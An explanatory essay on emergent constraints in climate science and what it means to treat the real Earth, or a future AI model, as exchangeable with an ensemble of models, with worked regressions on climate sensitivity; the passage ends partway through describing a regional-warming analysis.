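# Treating the real system as one more member of the model population: the Earth and future AI models

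## What is assumed when a regression across models is read for the real system?

Scientists sometimes estimate an unknown property of one system from a collection of similar systems. Climate scientists do this with climate models, which are computer programs that simulate the Earth's atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. They plot one property of the models against another, fit a line through the points, measure the first property on the real Earth, and use the line to estimate the second. AI forecasters do much the same with language models, the systems behind chatbots. They fit a curve across existing models and use it to predict how well another one will perform. In both cases, the fit includes no data point for the system being predicted, whether that is the Earth or an AI model that nobody has built yet. Using the fit to predict that system treats it as one more member of the collection.

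### Where climate models come from

A climate model solves equations for the motion and heat of air and water, step by step through simulated time, on a grid that covers the globe. Much of what matters for the climate, such as a single cloud or a rain shower, is smaller than a grid cell. Modellers represent these with approximate formulas, called parameterizations, that relate their average effect to quantities the grid does resolve. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020) explain in their review, *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, that several formulas are usually defensible and that first principles often cannot settle which is right. Groups around the world have chosen different formulas, so a few dozen climate models exist.

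Their choices have large effects on climate sensitivity, the long-run warming of the global surface after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. It ranges from 1.5 to 6 °C across contemporary climate models, according to Williamson and colleagues, and differences in how clouds respond to warming account for much of that range.

Weather forecasters can check a hurricane forecast against the hurricane within days, and after enough storms they know which formulas work. Williamson and colleagues point out that climate projections can't be tested repeatedly like this, because there is one Earth, it will go through this century once, and people need the projections beforehand.

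Most of the climate models used in this work take part in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), an international effort that sets common experiments for modelling groups to run and makes the output public. Climate scientists call the resulting set of models an ensemble, and a typical one has between 10 and 40 members. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's seventh phase.

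Nobody picked the members of a CMIP ensemble to represent a range of possibilities. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) describes how an ensemble holds whatever came in from institutions with the resources and interest to take part, which is why the literature speaks of "ensembles of opportunity". The groups also read the same papers and borrow each other's code, and some climate models are close to being duplicates. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, had already noted that the members of such ensembles share systematic errors.

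An opinion poll makes a useful contrast. A pollster starts from a list of voters, draws names at random, and can then work out how far the sample is likely to stray from the electorate. CMIP has no list behind it. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How Are Emergent Constraints Quantifying Uncertainty and What Do They Leave Behind?*, ask what would even be on one. Would it include future climate models, at resolutions that no computer can yet run? (This is Daniel Williamson, a different person from the Mark Williamson who led the 2020 review.)

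### From a scatter plot to a statement about the Earth

An emergent constraint is a relation across climate models between a quantity scientists can observe, the predictor x, and one they can't observe yet, the response y. Each model supplies one pair of values. Scientists measure the Earth's predictor, x*, and use the relation to narrow their estimate of its response, y*.

In the simplest case, bright snow retreats as the climate warms, and the darker ground absorbs more sunlight, which increases the warming. Climate models differ nearly threefold in the strength of this feedback. Satellites can measure the same feedback every spring, when snow melts back from its winter peak. Williamson and colleagues report that the spring feedback (x) and the feedback under climate change (y) lie close to a straight line in three successive generations of climate models, so a model whose spring feedback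 is too weak is likely to have a weak feedback under climate change as well.

Least-squares regression is the standard way to draw the line. It picks the intercept a and the slope b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line y = a + b·x. Each climate model's vertical distance from the line is its residual, and the standard deviation of the residuals is the residual spread. The line gives a central estimate of y for any value of x. A prediction interval shows how far off that estimate might be. It is a range that should contain the y of a single new case with a stated probability. It has to be wider than the uncertainty about the line's position, because the new case will have its own residual.

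### Climate sensitivity from the wobble in global temperature

The best-known attempt to do this for climate sensitivity is *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability* (Cox, Huntingford and Williamson, 2018). At the time, the IPCC's "likely" range (66% probability) for climate sensitivity had been 1.5 to 4.5 °C for more than 25 years.

Their predictor comes from a very simple picture of the climate, as a single body with heat capacity C that random pushes Q warm and cool:

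C · dT/dt = Q − λT

Here T is the departure of global temperature from its normal level, and λ measures how strongly the planet sheds extra heat for each degree of warming. A climate with a small λ drifts back slowly after a push, so its warm and cool spells last longer. The same small λ also means more warming in the end from a lasting push such as extra carbon dioxide, since climate sensitivity equals the heating from doubled carbon dioxide divided by λ. Slow recovery and high sensitivity therefore go together. Solving the equation for random pushes gives

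climate sensitivity = √2 · (Q₂ₓ / σ_Q) · Ψ, with Ψ = σ_T / √(−ln α)

where Q₂ₓ is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, σ_Q the size of the random pushes, σ_T the standard deviation of yearly global temperature, and α the correlation between one year's temperature and the next. Ψ is the predictor. It needs nothing but a temperature record.

Cox and colleagues computed Ψ from simulations of 1880 to 2016, removing the warming trend within moving windows of 55 years. They used 16 climate models from CMIP's fifth phase, one per modelling centre, so that centres with many entries would not dominate. The theory predicts a slope of 12.2 and the fitted slope was 12.1, which is impressive agreement. However, satellite records are too short to fix σ_Q for the real Earth, so the theoretical slope uses an average over the climate models. The fitted line also has a sizeable intercept, which comes from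 the climate models and is absent from the formula. Applied alone to the observed Ψ of 0.13 °C, the formula would give a climate sensitivity of about 1.6 °C.

Williamson and Sansom refitted the same data, and their numbers allow the whole calculation by hand. The intercept is 1.23, the slope 12.08 (12.06 in their preprint), and the residual spread 0.59 °C. The observed predictor is 0.13 °C with a standard error of 0.016. So the central estimate for the Earth is

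1.23 + 12.08 × 0.13 = 2.80 °C.

The width has several sources. The first is the residual spread. The second is the error in the observation, which the slope magnifies to about 0.19 °C (12.08 × 0.016). Williamson and colleagues give the rule for combining these, which is to take the square root of the sum of their squares.

The regression line is also somewhat uncertain because it is fitted to only sixteen points. Williamson and Sansom put the standard deviation of the intercept at 0.47 and that of the slope at 2.65. These errors have a correlation of −0.95, because a steeper line through the same points has to start lower. They therefore nearly cancel near the middle of the points, and the observed predictor value, 0.13, is not far from the middle. The line's uncertainty there is about 0.18 °C. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.58 °C, about as much as the residual spread.

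| Source of the width | Where the number comes from | Standard deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the climate models about their line | residual spread | 0.59 °C | 83% |
| Error in the observed predictor | 12.08 × 0.016 | 0.19 °C | 9% |
| Doubt about the line at x = 0.13 | errors in intercept and slope | 0.18 °C | 8% |
| Together | root of the summed squares | 0.65 °C | 100% |

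In a normal distribution, 66% of the probability lies within 0.95 standard deviations of the centre. Here that is 0.62 °C either way, which gives the interval of roughly 2.2 to 3.4 °C that both papers report. About 2% of the probability lies below 1.5 °C and less than half a percent above 4.5 °C. Cox and colleagues concluded from these small probabilities that very high sensitivities looked unlikely and that the hope of keeping warming under 2 °C looked better.

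Better data would hardly narrow this interval. A perfect measurement of Ψ and an unlimited supply of climate models of the same kind would together bring the 0.62 down to 0.56. The rest is scatter among climate models. One can see its place in the formula that Cox and colleagues use for the standard deviation of a prediction at x, before they add the observation error:

s · √(1 + 1/N + (x − x̄)² / (N·σₓ²))

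Here s is the residual spread, N is the number of climate models, x̄ is the average of their predictors and σₓ is the standard deviation of those predictors. The terms containing N represent uncertainty about the line and shrink as the ensemble grows. The 1 represents the new case's own departure from the line and does not shrink. When the new case is the Earth, the formula sets the size of that departure to what is typical of climate models, without using any measurement of the Earth.

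The result has not held up well as an estimate of climate sensitivity. A published reply, *Climate constraint reflects forced signal*, objected that it depends on which climate models are included in the fit and that it does not narrow the uncertainty. The relation then failed to hold in the next generation of climate models, CMIP6. All three original authors took part in a later study of why, *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024). The example is still useful because the arithmetic is the same for any other emergent constraint fitted with a straight line. It also shows that a line fitted to one set of climate models can fail for another set, even before anyone applies it to the Earth.

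### The step outside the data

AI forecasters use the same method. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) gathered about 100 publicly available language models from many developers and fitted curves relating scores on simple benchmarks to performance on harder tasks. From the simple scores, they predicted how well stronger language models, including GPT-4, would perform as agents, on tasks that require a series of actions. The simple scores correspond to Ψ, performance on the harder task corresponds to climate sensitivity, and the language model whose performance is being predicted corresponds to the Earth.

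We can check much about such a fit, including whether the points follow a line and whether the relation is due to chance. Chance is a real danger when the ensemble is small and each climate model produces many variables. Williamson and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary climate models that are just random number generators. With 100 outputs each, there are 4,950 pairs of variables to try, and in a small ensemble some pairs correlate strongly although nothing connects them. A theory that predicts the slope, as in the Ψ example, gives some protection, and so does testing the relation on cases left out of the fit. Cox and colleagues had set aside 23 further simulations for this test. With all 39 included, the relation weakened slightly, but the estimate for the Earth barely changed.

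But all these checks compare climate models with other climate models. Suppose that all the models lack some process, and that its absence makes each one's climate sensitivity 2 °C too low, whatever its value of Ψ. Williamson and Sansom mention that a scientist might reasonably believe in an error of this kind. The sixteen points would be where they are now, so the slope, the residual spread and the result of the left-out test would be the same. The interval would still run from 2.2 to 3.4 °C, but the Earth's climate sensitivity would be around 4.8 °C.

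So the regression needs a premise that is not in the data, namely that the target obeys the relation found among the models. For the prediction interval to mean what it appears to mean, the Earth's expected response, given its Ψ, must lie on the climate models' line, and the Earth must be about as likely as a climate model to stray from that line, and by about as much. Researchers who work on emergent constraints state the first condition openly. Williamson and colleagues list among the requirements that "this relationship should also be shared by the real world". Researchers usually assume the second condition without saying so, when they use the standard formula for a prediction interval.

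Reading a regression across models for the real system assumes that the real system can be treated as one more member of the model population. In most uses of regression, random sampling justifies this premise. A doctor can fit weight against height in a random sample of adults and then predict the weight of another adult drawn in the same way. The Earth was not drawn from a population of climate models, and Williamson and Sansom call the idea that it might as well have been "indefensible". They consider a weaker premise, exchangeability, which requires a judgement about the target and the models but no random draw. That judgement also has to come from outside the fit. The premise may be easier to believe for language models, which at least share a general method of construction, but it is harder to believe when the target is stronger than any model in the collection. In both fields, the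 step from the models to the target still needs a justification.

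## What does it mean to call the real system exchangeable with its models?

Exchangeability is a property of a person's beliefs about a set of things. The things are exchangeable for that person if swapping their labels would change none of the probabilities the person assigns. Williamson and Sansom describe this as "indifference over labels". Formally, the quantities X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable if they have the same joint probability distribution in every order (Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, *Information-theoretic de Finetti-style theorems*).

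Exchangeable quantities need not be independent, as a small example shows. An urn holds ten balls. Someone tossed a coin to decide how to fill it, either with eight red balls and two white ones or with two red and eight white. A player who doesn't know the result draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. The probability of red followed by white is

½ × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16,

and white followed by red has the same probability. The order of the colours never matters, so the draws are exchangeable. But the first draw still changes what the player should expect from the second. Before any draw, the probability of red is 0.5. After one red ball, the urn is probably the mostly red one (with probability 0.8), and the probability that the next ball is red rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The first ball has no physical effect on the second. The player has simply learned something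 about the urn.

Climate scientists need to be able to learn in this way. If they regarded the Earth and the climate models as strictly independent, no amount of model output could change what they believe about the Earth.

### De Finetti's theorem

In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable series has the same structure as the urn. For any n members of such a series,

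p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ p(y₁|θ) · p(y₂|θ) · … · p(yₙ|θ) · π(θ) dθ.

Here θ is whatever is unknown about the source of the values, and π(θ) is a probability distribution over the possibilities for θ. Once θ is fixed, the values are independent draws from one distribution. The integral averages over the possibilities for θ. For the urn, θ is the share of red balls, and π puts half its weight on 0.8 and half on 0.2, so the integral reduces to a sum like the one above.

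A person who judges a series exchangeable can therefore calculate as if the values were independent draws from a single unknown distribution. No actual urn or population of climate models has to exist. A version of the theorem also holds for regression, with p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ) in place of p(yᵢ|θ).

De Finetti's theorem can fail for a finite collection. Suppose a player draws both balls, without replacement, from an urn holding one red and one white. The two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but two reds are impossible. In de Finetti's integral, the probability of two reds is the average of θ², where θ is the chance of drawing red. That average is zero only if θ is certain to be zero, and then neither draw could be red, although one of them always is.

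Diaconis and Freedman, in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), bounded the size of this failure. If k quantities belong to a longer exchangeable series of length n, their distribution lies within 2ck/n of a mixture of independent draws, where c is the number of values each quantity can take. If that number is infinite, the bound is k(k − 1)/n. For sixteen climate models this is 240/n, which falls to 0.01 only when n reaches 24,000. That is a worst case, and many finite collections are exactly such mixtures. Still, relying on the theorem for sixteen climate models requires thinking of them as the start of a much longer series. Williamson and Sansom include the theorem "for interest only" and take from it the practical advice to treat the models as a sample from some unknown distribution.

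### Four judgements that are easy to confuse

Calling "the models and the Earth" exchangeable can mean several things, and they differ a lot in strength.

| Judgement | What a person who makes it believes |
|---|---|
| Exchangeable models | The names of the climate models make no difference to what one should expect of them. This leaves the Earth out. |
| Full exchangeability | The Earth could swap labels with any climate model without changing any probability, for x or for y. |
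| Conditional exchangeability | Given the value of x, it makes no difference to one's beliefs about y whether the system is a climate model or the Earth. |
| Random draw | The Earth and the climate models are independent draws from one population. |

Treating just the climate models as exchangeable is already a substantive assumption. Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2017) point out in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models* that it means expecting all the models to perform equally well before seeing their output, and regarding every pair as equally dependent. But two versions of a climate model from the same centre have more in common than two models from different centres. Cox and colleagues made the assumption easier to accept by keeping one model per centre.

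Full exchangeability treats the Earth "as though it were just another computer model", as Sansom and colleagues put it. The assumption applies to the predictor, x, as well as the response. If the Earth and sixteen climate models are exchangeable in x, the Earth is equally likely to hold any of the seventeen ranks, so the probability that its value, x*, lies outside the range of the models is only 2/17, or about 12%.

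Conditional exchangeability has no such consequence, because it concerns y once x is known and places no limit on x*. Suppose the temperature record had given a Ψ (the measure of temperature variability that Cox and colleagues used) of 0.35 °C, higher than in any of their sixteen climate models. Conditional exchangeability would not have ruled out using the regression, which would have returned 1.23 + 12.08 × 0.35 = 5.5 °C. The uncertainty about the line's position would have grown from 0.18 °C to 0.50 °C, and the assumption that the line stays straight would have mattered much more.

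The random draw is the strongest of the four. It implies full exchangeability, which implies conditional exchangeability, and neither implication works in reverse. The random draw is also a claim about how the Earth and the climate models came about, whereas exchangeability only describes what an analyst believes. Williamson and Sansom also consider bringing real randomness into the regression by supposing that each climate model strays from the line by chance. Since climate models are deterministic programs, the chance would have to come from the weather conditions at the start of each run. Every model would then need the same amount of this variability, which Williamson and Sansom think is hard to defend.

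### Where the regression uses the judgement

Williamson and Sansom show that the standard calculation for an emergent constraint needs only conditional exchangeability, together with a straight line and a normal distribution. They do this by rewriting it as a Bayesian regression. In a Bayesian calculation one starts with a probability distribution for the unknown quantities, the prior, and updates it with data. The unknowns here are the intercept a, the slope b and the residual spread s. For each climate model,

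yᵢ given xᵢ ~ Normal(a + b·xᵢ, s²).

The prior is π(a, b, s²) ∝ 1/s². Statisticians call this a reference prior because it is meant to add as little information as possible. With it, the Bayesian regression gives the same intervals as ordinary least squares.

The next step is the prediction for the Earth:

p(y* | x*, data) = ∫ Normal(y* | a + b·x*, s²) · p(a, b, s² | data) da db ds².

The second factor under the integral represents what we have learned from the climate models about the line and the scatter. The first factor applies the same a, b and s to the Earth, a step that relies on conditional exchangeability. (Accounting for the observation error in x* requires one more averaging step.) With Ψ as the predictor, this calculation reproduces the interval of 2.2 to 3.4 °C.

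I don't think the prior is the problem. Taken literally, the reference prior does mean that the slope is as likely to lie between a million and a million and one as between 12 and 13, which Williamson and Sansom call "preposterous". But when they replaced it with a prior under which slopes beyond about ±100 and intercepts beyond ±10 °C would be surprising, the result hardly changed.

 

### What the judgement rules out

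Exchangeability depends on what a person knows. Suppose someone writes the x and y of sixteen climate models on unnamed cards, adds a card for the Earth (pretending that y* is known) and shuffles them. Anyone who sees only the cards has no reason to treat one differently from another. A climate scientist who knows which card is the Earth's does have a reason, because the Earth has real clouds, oceans and forests where the models have approximations.

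Conditional exchangeability depends on whether this knowledge should change the scientist's expectations about y at a given x. Williamson and Sansom explain that a scientist who judges the Earth conditionally exchangeable with the models believes that the models are not systematically missing any real process that would make the Earth's behaviour distinguishable from theirs. They add that the statistician Jonathan Rougier and colleagues had dismissed the idea out of hand and proposed a weaker link between the Earth and the models.

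A missing process doesn't always invalidate the judgement of exchangeability. Until recently many climate models had no nitrogen cycle, although a shortage of nitrogen limits how much extra carbon dioxide can increase plant growth. One would expect such models to overestimate how much carbon the land will store. But Williamson and colleagues mention an emergent constraint on land carbon for which two models with a nitrogen cycle lay close to the line formed by models without one. This could happen if the process changes x and y together and so moves a model along the line, but the evidence from only two models is weak.

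By contrast, exchangeability fails in their example of rain caught on leaves. Some of this rain evaporates without reaching the soil, and many climate models underestimate how much. A model can make up for the error by letting plants release too much water from the soil, so that its total evaporation looks right. If a researcher uses plant evaporation as the predictor, the Earth's correct x* corresponds to the wrong place on the models' line, and the estimate of y* is biased even with a perfect measurement.

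Exchangeability requires the whole distribution of y to be the same for the Earth as for the models, including its width. Missing processes can therefore violate it even if nobody knows whether they raise or lower y. The central estimate could stay where it is, but the Earth might still lie further from the line than a climate model typically does. Williamson and Sansom therefore conclude that anyone who can name even one systematic bias, or one missing process known to affect the response, has to accept that the standard interval is too narrow.

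They don't reject the judgement in every case, though. Where mathematical and physical arguments establish the linear relation well, they think a scientist could plausibly have no strong views about systematic departures from it. The regression can then be defended as a summary of what the scientist knows, even though the real climate is far more complicated than a straight line. This defence depends heavily on a good physical argument.

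### Two predictors that give different answers

Climate sensitivity is a hard test for this defence, because physical arguments support predictors that point to quite different values. Sherwood, Bony and Dufresne, in *Spread in model climate sensitivity traced to atmospheric convective mixing* (2014), used the strength of mixing between the lower and middle levels of the tropical atmosphere as a predictor. This mixing carries moisture up out of the layer where low clouds form. As the climate warms, the drying grows by 5 to 7% per degree, while evaporation from the surface grows by only about 2%. The layer dries out, and low clouds shrink and reflect less sunlight to space. The stronger the initial mixing, the more this drying amplifies warming.

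Sherwood and colleagues measured the mixing with an index that adds a small-scale part, based on temperature and humidity, to a large-scale part, based on air circulation. Across 43 climate models, the index accounted for about half the variance in climate sensitivity. The observed index was high, and all 15 models with a sensitivity below 3 °C had index values below the observed range. The team concluded that the most likely sensitivity was about 4 °C, with a lower limit of about 3 °C, but acknowledged that feedbacks missing from all the models could change this estimate, a possibility that conditional exchangeability excludes.

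Williamson and Sansom refitted this relation using only models from CMIP's fifth phase and obtained a 66% interval of 3.59 to 5.02 °C. The interval from Ψ ends at 3.41 °C, so the two don't overlap. Cox and colleagues had noticed the conflict and wrote that their result was at odds with a lower limit as high as 3 °C.

The two intervals can be compatible despite the gap between them. A 66% interval should miss the true value about a third of the time, and a sensitivity of 3.5 °C would lie just outside both. If both distributions are roughly normal, the one from Ψ gives a probability of about one in nine to values above 3.6 °C, and the one from mixing gives about the same probability to values below 3.4 °C.

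The deeper conflict is between the judgements behind the two regressions. Someone who uses the Ψ regression expects the Earth to lie on the Ψ line, give or take the usual scatter. But if the mixing regression is right and the sensitivity is about 4.3 °C, the Earth lies 1.5 °C above the Ψ line, or two and a half times the residual spread. Someone who accepts the mixing result should therefore expect a large positive residual in the Ψ regression, where the standard calculation uses an expected residual of zero. The same problem arises in reverse. Williamson and Sansom call the judgements "incompatible" because each sets the expected residual from its own line to zero, and the two lines give different sensitivities for the Earth.

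Both could hold in the sense that a person could expect 2.8 °C after learning only Ψ, and 4.3 °C after learning only the mixing index. But both measurements are public, and someone who knows both needs a probability for y* given the two together. Reporting either interval as one's full uncertainty means treating the other measurement as irrelevant.

Physical reasoning doesn't settle which predictor to prefer, since both have a proposed mechanism. Later tests don't clearly favour mixing either. Williamson and colleagues report that the relation between mixing and climate sensitivity was weaker in CMIP6, though still statistically significant, and that it appeared only with certain formulas for convection in experiments that varied the settings of individual climate models.

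### Using both predictors at once

Williamson and Sansom warn against averaging the published intervals or looking for the range where most of them overlap. Each interval expresses the judgement of the scientists who produced it, so pooling them produces a survey of scientists' opinions. Giving extra weight to intervals that overlap would be especially misleading.

The proper alternative is to regress on both predictors, y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. This requires both values for every climate model in the fit. It also requires a new judgement that, among systems with the same Ψ and the same mixing index, knowing which one is the Earth would make no difference to beliefs about y. This judgement doesn't follow from the two separate ones, so a scientist would have to argue for it.

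The result also depends on how strongly the two predictors are correlated across the climate models. Take a made-up ensemble in which each predictor has a correlation of 0.7 with y, and measure everything in standard deviations from the ensemble average. Let the Earth be at −1 on one predictor and +1 on the other, a cruder version of the real situation. Used separately, the predictors give estimates of −0.7 and +0.7, each with a residual spread of 0.71. Used together, they give an estimate of 0, but the spread varies greatly:

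| Correlation between the predictors | Residual spread of the joint regression | How unusual the Earth's combination is among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 1.4 standard deviations |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 2.0 standard deviations |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 4.5 standard deviations |

The last column compares the difference between the Earth's two predictor values with the same difference in the climate models. If the predictors are nearly unrelated, the Earth's combination is ordinary and the joint estimate is very precise. If they are closely related, the second predictor adds almost nothing, and hardly any climate model combines a low value of one with a high value of the other. The regression then extrapolates, even though each of the Earth's values is typical on its own.

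Williamson and colleagues report that many published predictors of climate sensitivity are strongly correlated with one another. They see two likely explanations when such predictors still give different estimates: some of the observations may be biased, or the Earth may not share the models' relation for at least one predictor. In the second case, conditional exchangeability is false for that predictor, and regression across the climate models alone cannot identify which one it is.

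## Are the models scattered around the truth, or is the truth one more draw?

The standard regression gives the Earth a residual about as large as a climate model's. In the 2000s, several statisticians assumed instead that the climate models scatter around the real climate, which sits at the centre and needs no residual. The choice between these two assumptions determines how much anyone can learn by adding more models.

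Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, took definitions of both pictures from an IPCC expert meeting and wrote them as equations. Take a single quantity, such as climate sensitivity, with the value y* for the Earth and the values y₁, …, y_N for N climate models. On the truth-centred reading,

yᵢ = y* + eᵢ.

The errors eᵢ are independent of one another, average out at zero and have a standard deviation σ. On the exchangeable reading,

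yᵢ = c + eᵢ and y* = c + e*.

Here c is the centre of a distribution that covers both the models and the Earth, and e* is the Earth's departure from that centre. This departure is independent of the models' departures and has the same standard deviation, σ. (This is de Finetti's structure again, with c and σ as his unknown θ.) So the Earth, like each of the models, lies at some typical distance from the centre rather than at it.

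The equations also differ in their starting point, since the truth-centred one starts from the Earth and adds an error to get a model. Stephenson, Collins and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical problems in the probabilistic prediction of climate change*, draw an odd consequence from this. Before seeing any output, anyone who holds the truth-centred reading must be less certain about the average of the models than about the real climate, however many models there are, because the average is the real climate plus some leftover error. On the exchangeable reading, they must be less certain about the real climate, because the average of many models settles near c and the Earth could be some way from it.

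### What follows for an average of models

Suppose a scientist estimates y* by averaging the N models. On the truth-centred reading, the error of this ensemble mean is the average of N independent errors. Its variance is σ²/N, so its typical size, σ/√N, shrinks towards zero as the ensemble grows.

If the Earth is exchangeable with the models, the error of the ensemble mean is the average of the eᵢ minus e*. Averaging over more models shrinks the first term but not the second, because there is only one Earth. The variance of the error is σ²/N + σ², so as N grows, the typical error levels off at σ, the spread of the ensemble.

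On the truth-centred reading, the errors of two models, i and j, are eᵢ and eⱼ, and their correlation is zero. On the exchangeable reading, the errors are eᵢ − e* and eⱼ − e*. Each has a variance of 2σ², and the shared term e* gives them a covariance of σ², so their correlation is σ²/(2σ²), or one half.

A correlation of one half between the models' errors would appear even if no modelling group had ever seen another's code, because every error is measured from the same Earth. If the Earth lies to one side of the centre of the models, most of them will miss it in the same direction. The correlation does not by itself show that groups have copied from one another, though they may well have.

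The two readings also differ in how much the mean improves on a typical single model. On the truth-centred reading, a single model is off by σ and the mean by σ/√N, so the mean is better by a factor of √N, which grows without limit as models are added. On the exchangeable reading, a single model is off by √2·σ and the mean can never do better than σ, so the mean's error is at most about 29% smaller, a factor of √2.

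| | Truth-centred | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of one model | σ | 1.41σ |
| Typical error of the mean of 16 models | 0.25σ | 1.03σ |
| Typical error of the mean of unlimited models | 0 | σ |
| Correlation between the errors of two models | 0 | ½ |
| Reduction in error from using the mean of 16 models | 75% | 27% |
| Reduction in error from using the mean of unlimited models | 100% | 29% |

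Christiansen (2020), in *The Blessings of high Dimensionality*, derives the 29% from geometry. Climate scientists often score a model on a whole map, where each grid cell is a dimension. With that many dimensions, independent departures from the centre almost always have nearly the same length and point at right angles to each other. The centre, the Earth and any one model then form a right-angled triangle with two equal sides. The ensemble mean is at the right angle, so the model is √2 times as far from the Earth as the mean is. On a detailed map, nearly every model should therefore be worse than the mean by about the same amount.

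For a single number, the ensemble mean's advantage over individual models holds only on average. If the exchangeable reading is right and the distribution is normal, any given model has a 35% chance of being closer to the Earth's climate sensitivity than the mean of a very large ensemble.

Christiansen also gives a formula that contains both readings. The squared error of the mean of K models is roughly

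B² + σ²_obs + σ²_mod/K,

where B is a bias that all the models share, σ_mod is the spread of the models around their centre and σ_obs is the corresponding spread for the Earth. Setting B and σ_obs to zero gives the truth-centred reading. Setting B to zero and σ_obs equal to σ_mod gives the exchangeable one. There is plenty of room between these cases and beyond them, since nothing forces σ_obs to be either zero or equal to σ_mod, or B to vanish.

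None of this means that a good score for the ensemble mean favours the truth-centred reading. Annan and Hargreaves point to an identity that holds for any set of numbers at all:

average squared error of the models = average squared distance of the models from their mean + squared error of the mean.

Suppose two models give 2 and 4, and the truth is 5. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. Their mean, 3, has a squared error of 4, and each model lies 1 from the mean, so the right-hand side is 1 + 4. The mean beats the average model even though both models are too low, and it would still do so if the truth were 100. Only the size of its advantage helps distinguish the two readings. With many models, the mean's squared error vanishes on the truth-centred reading, while on the exchangeable reading it should be about as large as the models' average squared distance from their mean.

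### Two ranges for climate sensitivity

Nineteen of the climate models behind the IPCC's 2007 report have a published climate sensitivity. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, note that the truth-centred reading of these values would give a 95% interval for the Earth's sensitivity of 3.2 ± 0.3 °C. With the same data and the same normal distribution, the exchangeable reading gives an interval √20 (about 4.5) times as wide.

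One can make the comparison by counting, without assuming a normal distribution. On the truth-centred reading, each model is as likely to lie above the truth as below it, so the 19 models are like 19 coin tosses. Nineteen tosses produce at least six heads and at least six tails about 94% of the time. The truth should therefore lie between the sixth-lowest and sixth-highest models, which gives a range of 2.7 to 3.4 °C with slightly more than 90% probability.

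If the Earth is exchangeable with the models, it is equally likely to hold any of the twenty ranks among the twenty systems. In eighteen of those ranks it lies between the lowest model and the highest, so the 90% range is the full range of the ensemble, 2.1 to 4.4 °C. The lowest and highest models alone set its ends. Leaving out the two lowest and the two highest models gives a 70% range of 2.3 to 4.3 °C, which depends less on individual outliers.

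The truth-centred range is hard to believe. It would mean that a table of model results, without any measurement of the Earth, was enough to settle a question on which the IPCC's "likely" range had stayed three degrees wide for decades. A natural response is that the nineteen models share too much code to count as nineteen independent models. Pennell and Reichler (2011) estimated that the ensemble of that generation held about eight "effectively independent" models.

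Annan and Hargreaves show that this correction doesn't help nearly enough. If eight models scattered independently around the truth, each would be equally likely to fall above or below it, and all eight would fall on the same side only once in 128 times. Their full range of 2.1 to 4.4 °C would then be a 99% interval, and the IPCC could call it "virtually certain" that the Earth lay inside. The same would be true of every other quantity the models calculate. On the exchangeable reading, the range of eight models has only a 7 in 9 chance, or 78%, of containing the Earth. The trouble with the narrow range comes mainly from assuming that the models are centred on the truth, and reducing the number of models doesn't change that assumption.

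### The uncertainty of the line and of a new draw

In an emergent constraint the models scatter around a line, and the two readings differ over where the Earth lies in relation to it. On the truth-centred reading the Earth lies exactly on the line:

y* = a + b·x*.

On the exchangeable reading it has a residual of its own, of the same typical size as a model's:

y* = a + b·x* + e*.

Since e* averages zero, the central estimate at a given x* is the same. For the relation that Cox and colleagues found between climate sensitivity and Ψ, their measure of temperature variability, it is 2.80 °C either way. The standard deviation is a different matter. On the truth-centred reading it is

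s · √(1/N + (x* − x̄)² / (N·σₓ²)),

which is the standard prediction formula without the 1 under the root, so it vanishes as the ensemble grows.

A truth-centred regression treats the Earth as an average, while an exchangeable regression treats it as one more individual. Statistics textbooks teach both versions, for different questions. Suppose a doctor has fitted weight against height and wants the average weight of all adults who are 170 cm tall. The only uncertainty is in the fitted line, and enough data will make it as small as the doctor likes. If the doctor instead wants the weight of the next patient of that height, the uncertainty also includes how much people of the same height differ, which no amount of data removes.

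The Ψ regression line is most certain at the models' average Ψ. Its standard deviation there is the residual spread divided by √16, or 0.15 °C, compared with 0.18 °C at the Earth's Ψ. The following comparison of the two readings leaves out the error in the observation.

| Number of climate models | Standard deviation with the Earth on the line | Standard deviation with the Earth as a new draw |
|---|---|---|
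| 16 | 0.18 °C | 0.62 °C |
| 64, scattered in the same way | 0.09 °C | 0.60 °C |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.59 °C |

Both calculations use the same slope, the same sixteen model points and the same measurement of Ψ. Leaving out observation error, the 66% interval for climate sensitivity is about 2.6 to 3.0 °C if the Earth lies on the line (the truth-centred reading) and about 2.2 to 3.4 °C if it is a new draw (the exchangeable reading). The difference is larger in the tails. With observation error included and normal distributions throughout, the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 3.5 °C is less than half a percent on the truth-centred reading and about 14% on the exchangeable one.

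### Nine models and twenty-two regions

The best-known truth-centred analysis is Tebaldi, Smith and colleagues (2004), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Projections of Regional Climate Change*. They wanted probabilities for warming in each of 22 land regions, and they had nine climate models, whose climate sensitivities ran from 1.25 to 4.53 °C. For one region and one season, call the true present temperature μ and the true future temperature ν. Model i simulates a present temperature Xᵢ and a future temperature Yᵢ, and the basic version of their statistical model is

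Xᵢ ~ Normal(μ, 1/λᵢ),
Yᵢ ~ Normal(ν, 1/(θλᵢ)).

The number λᵢ is the model's precision, the reciprocal of its variance, and θ allows that precision to differ in the future. The observed present temperature, X₀, also scatters around μ, with a precision λ₀ that reflects natural variability.

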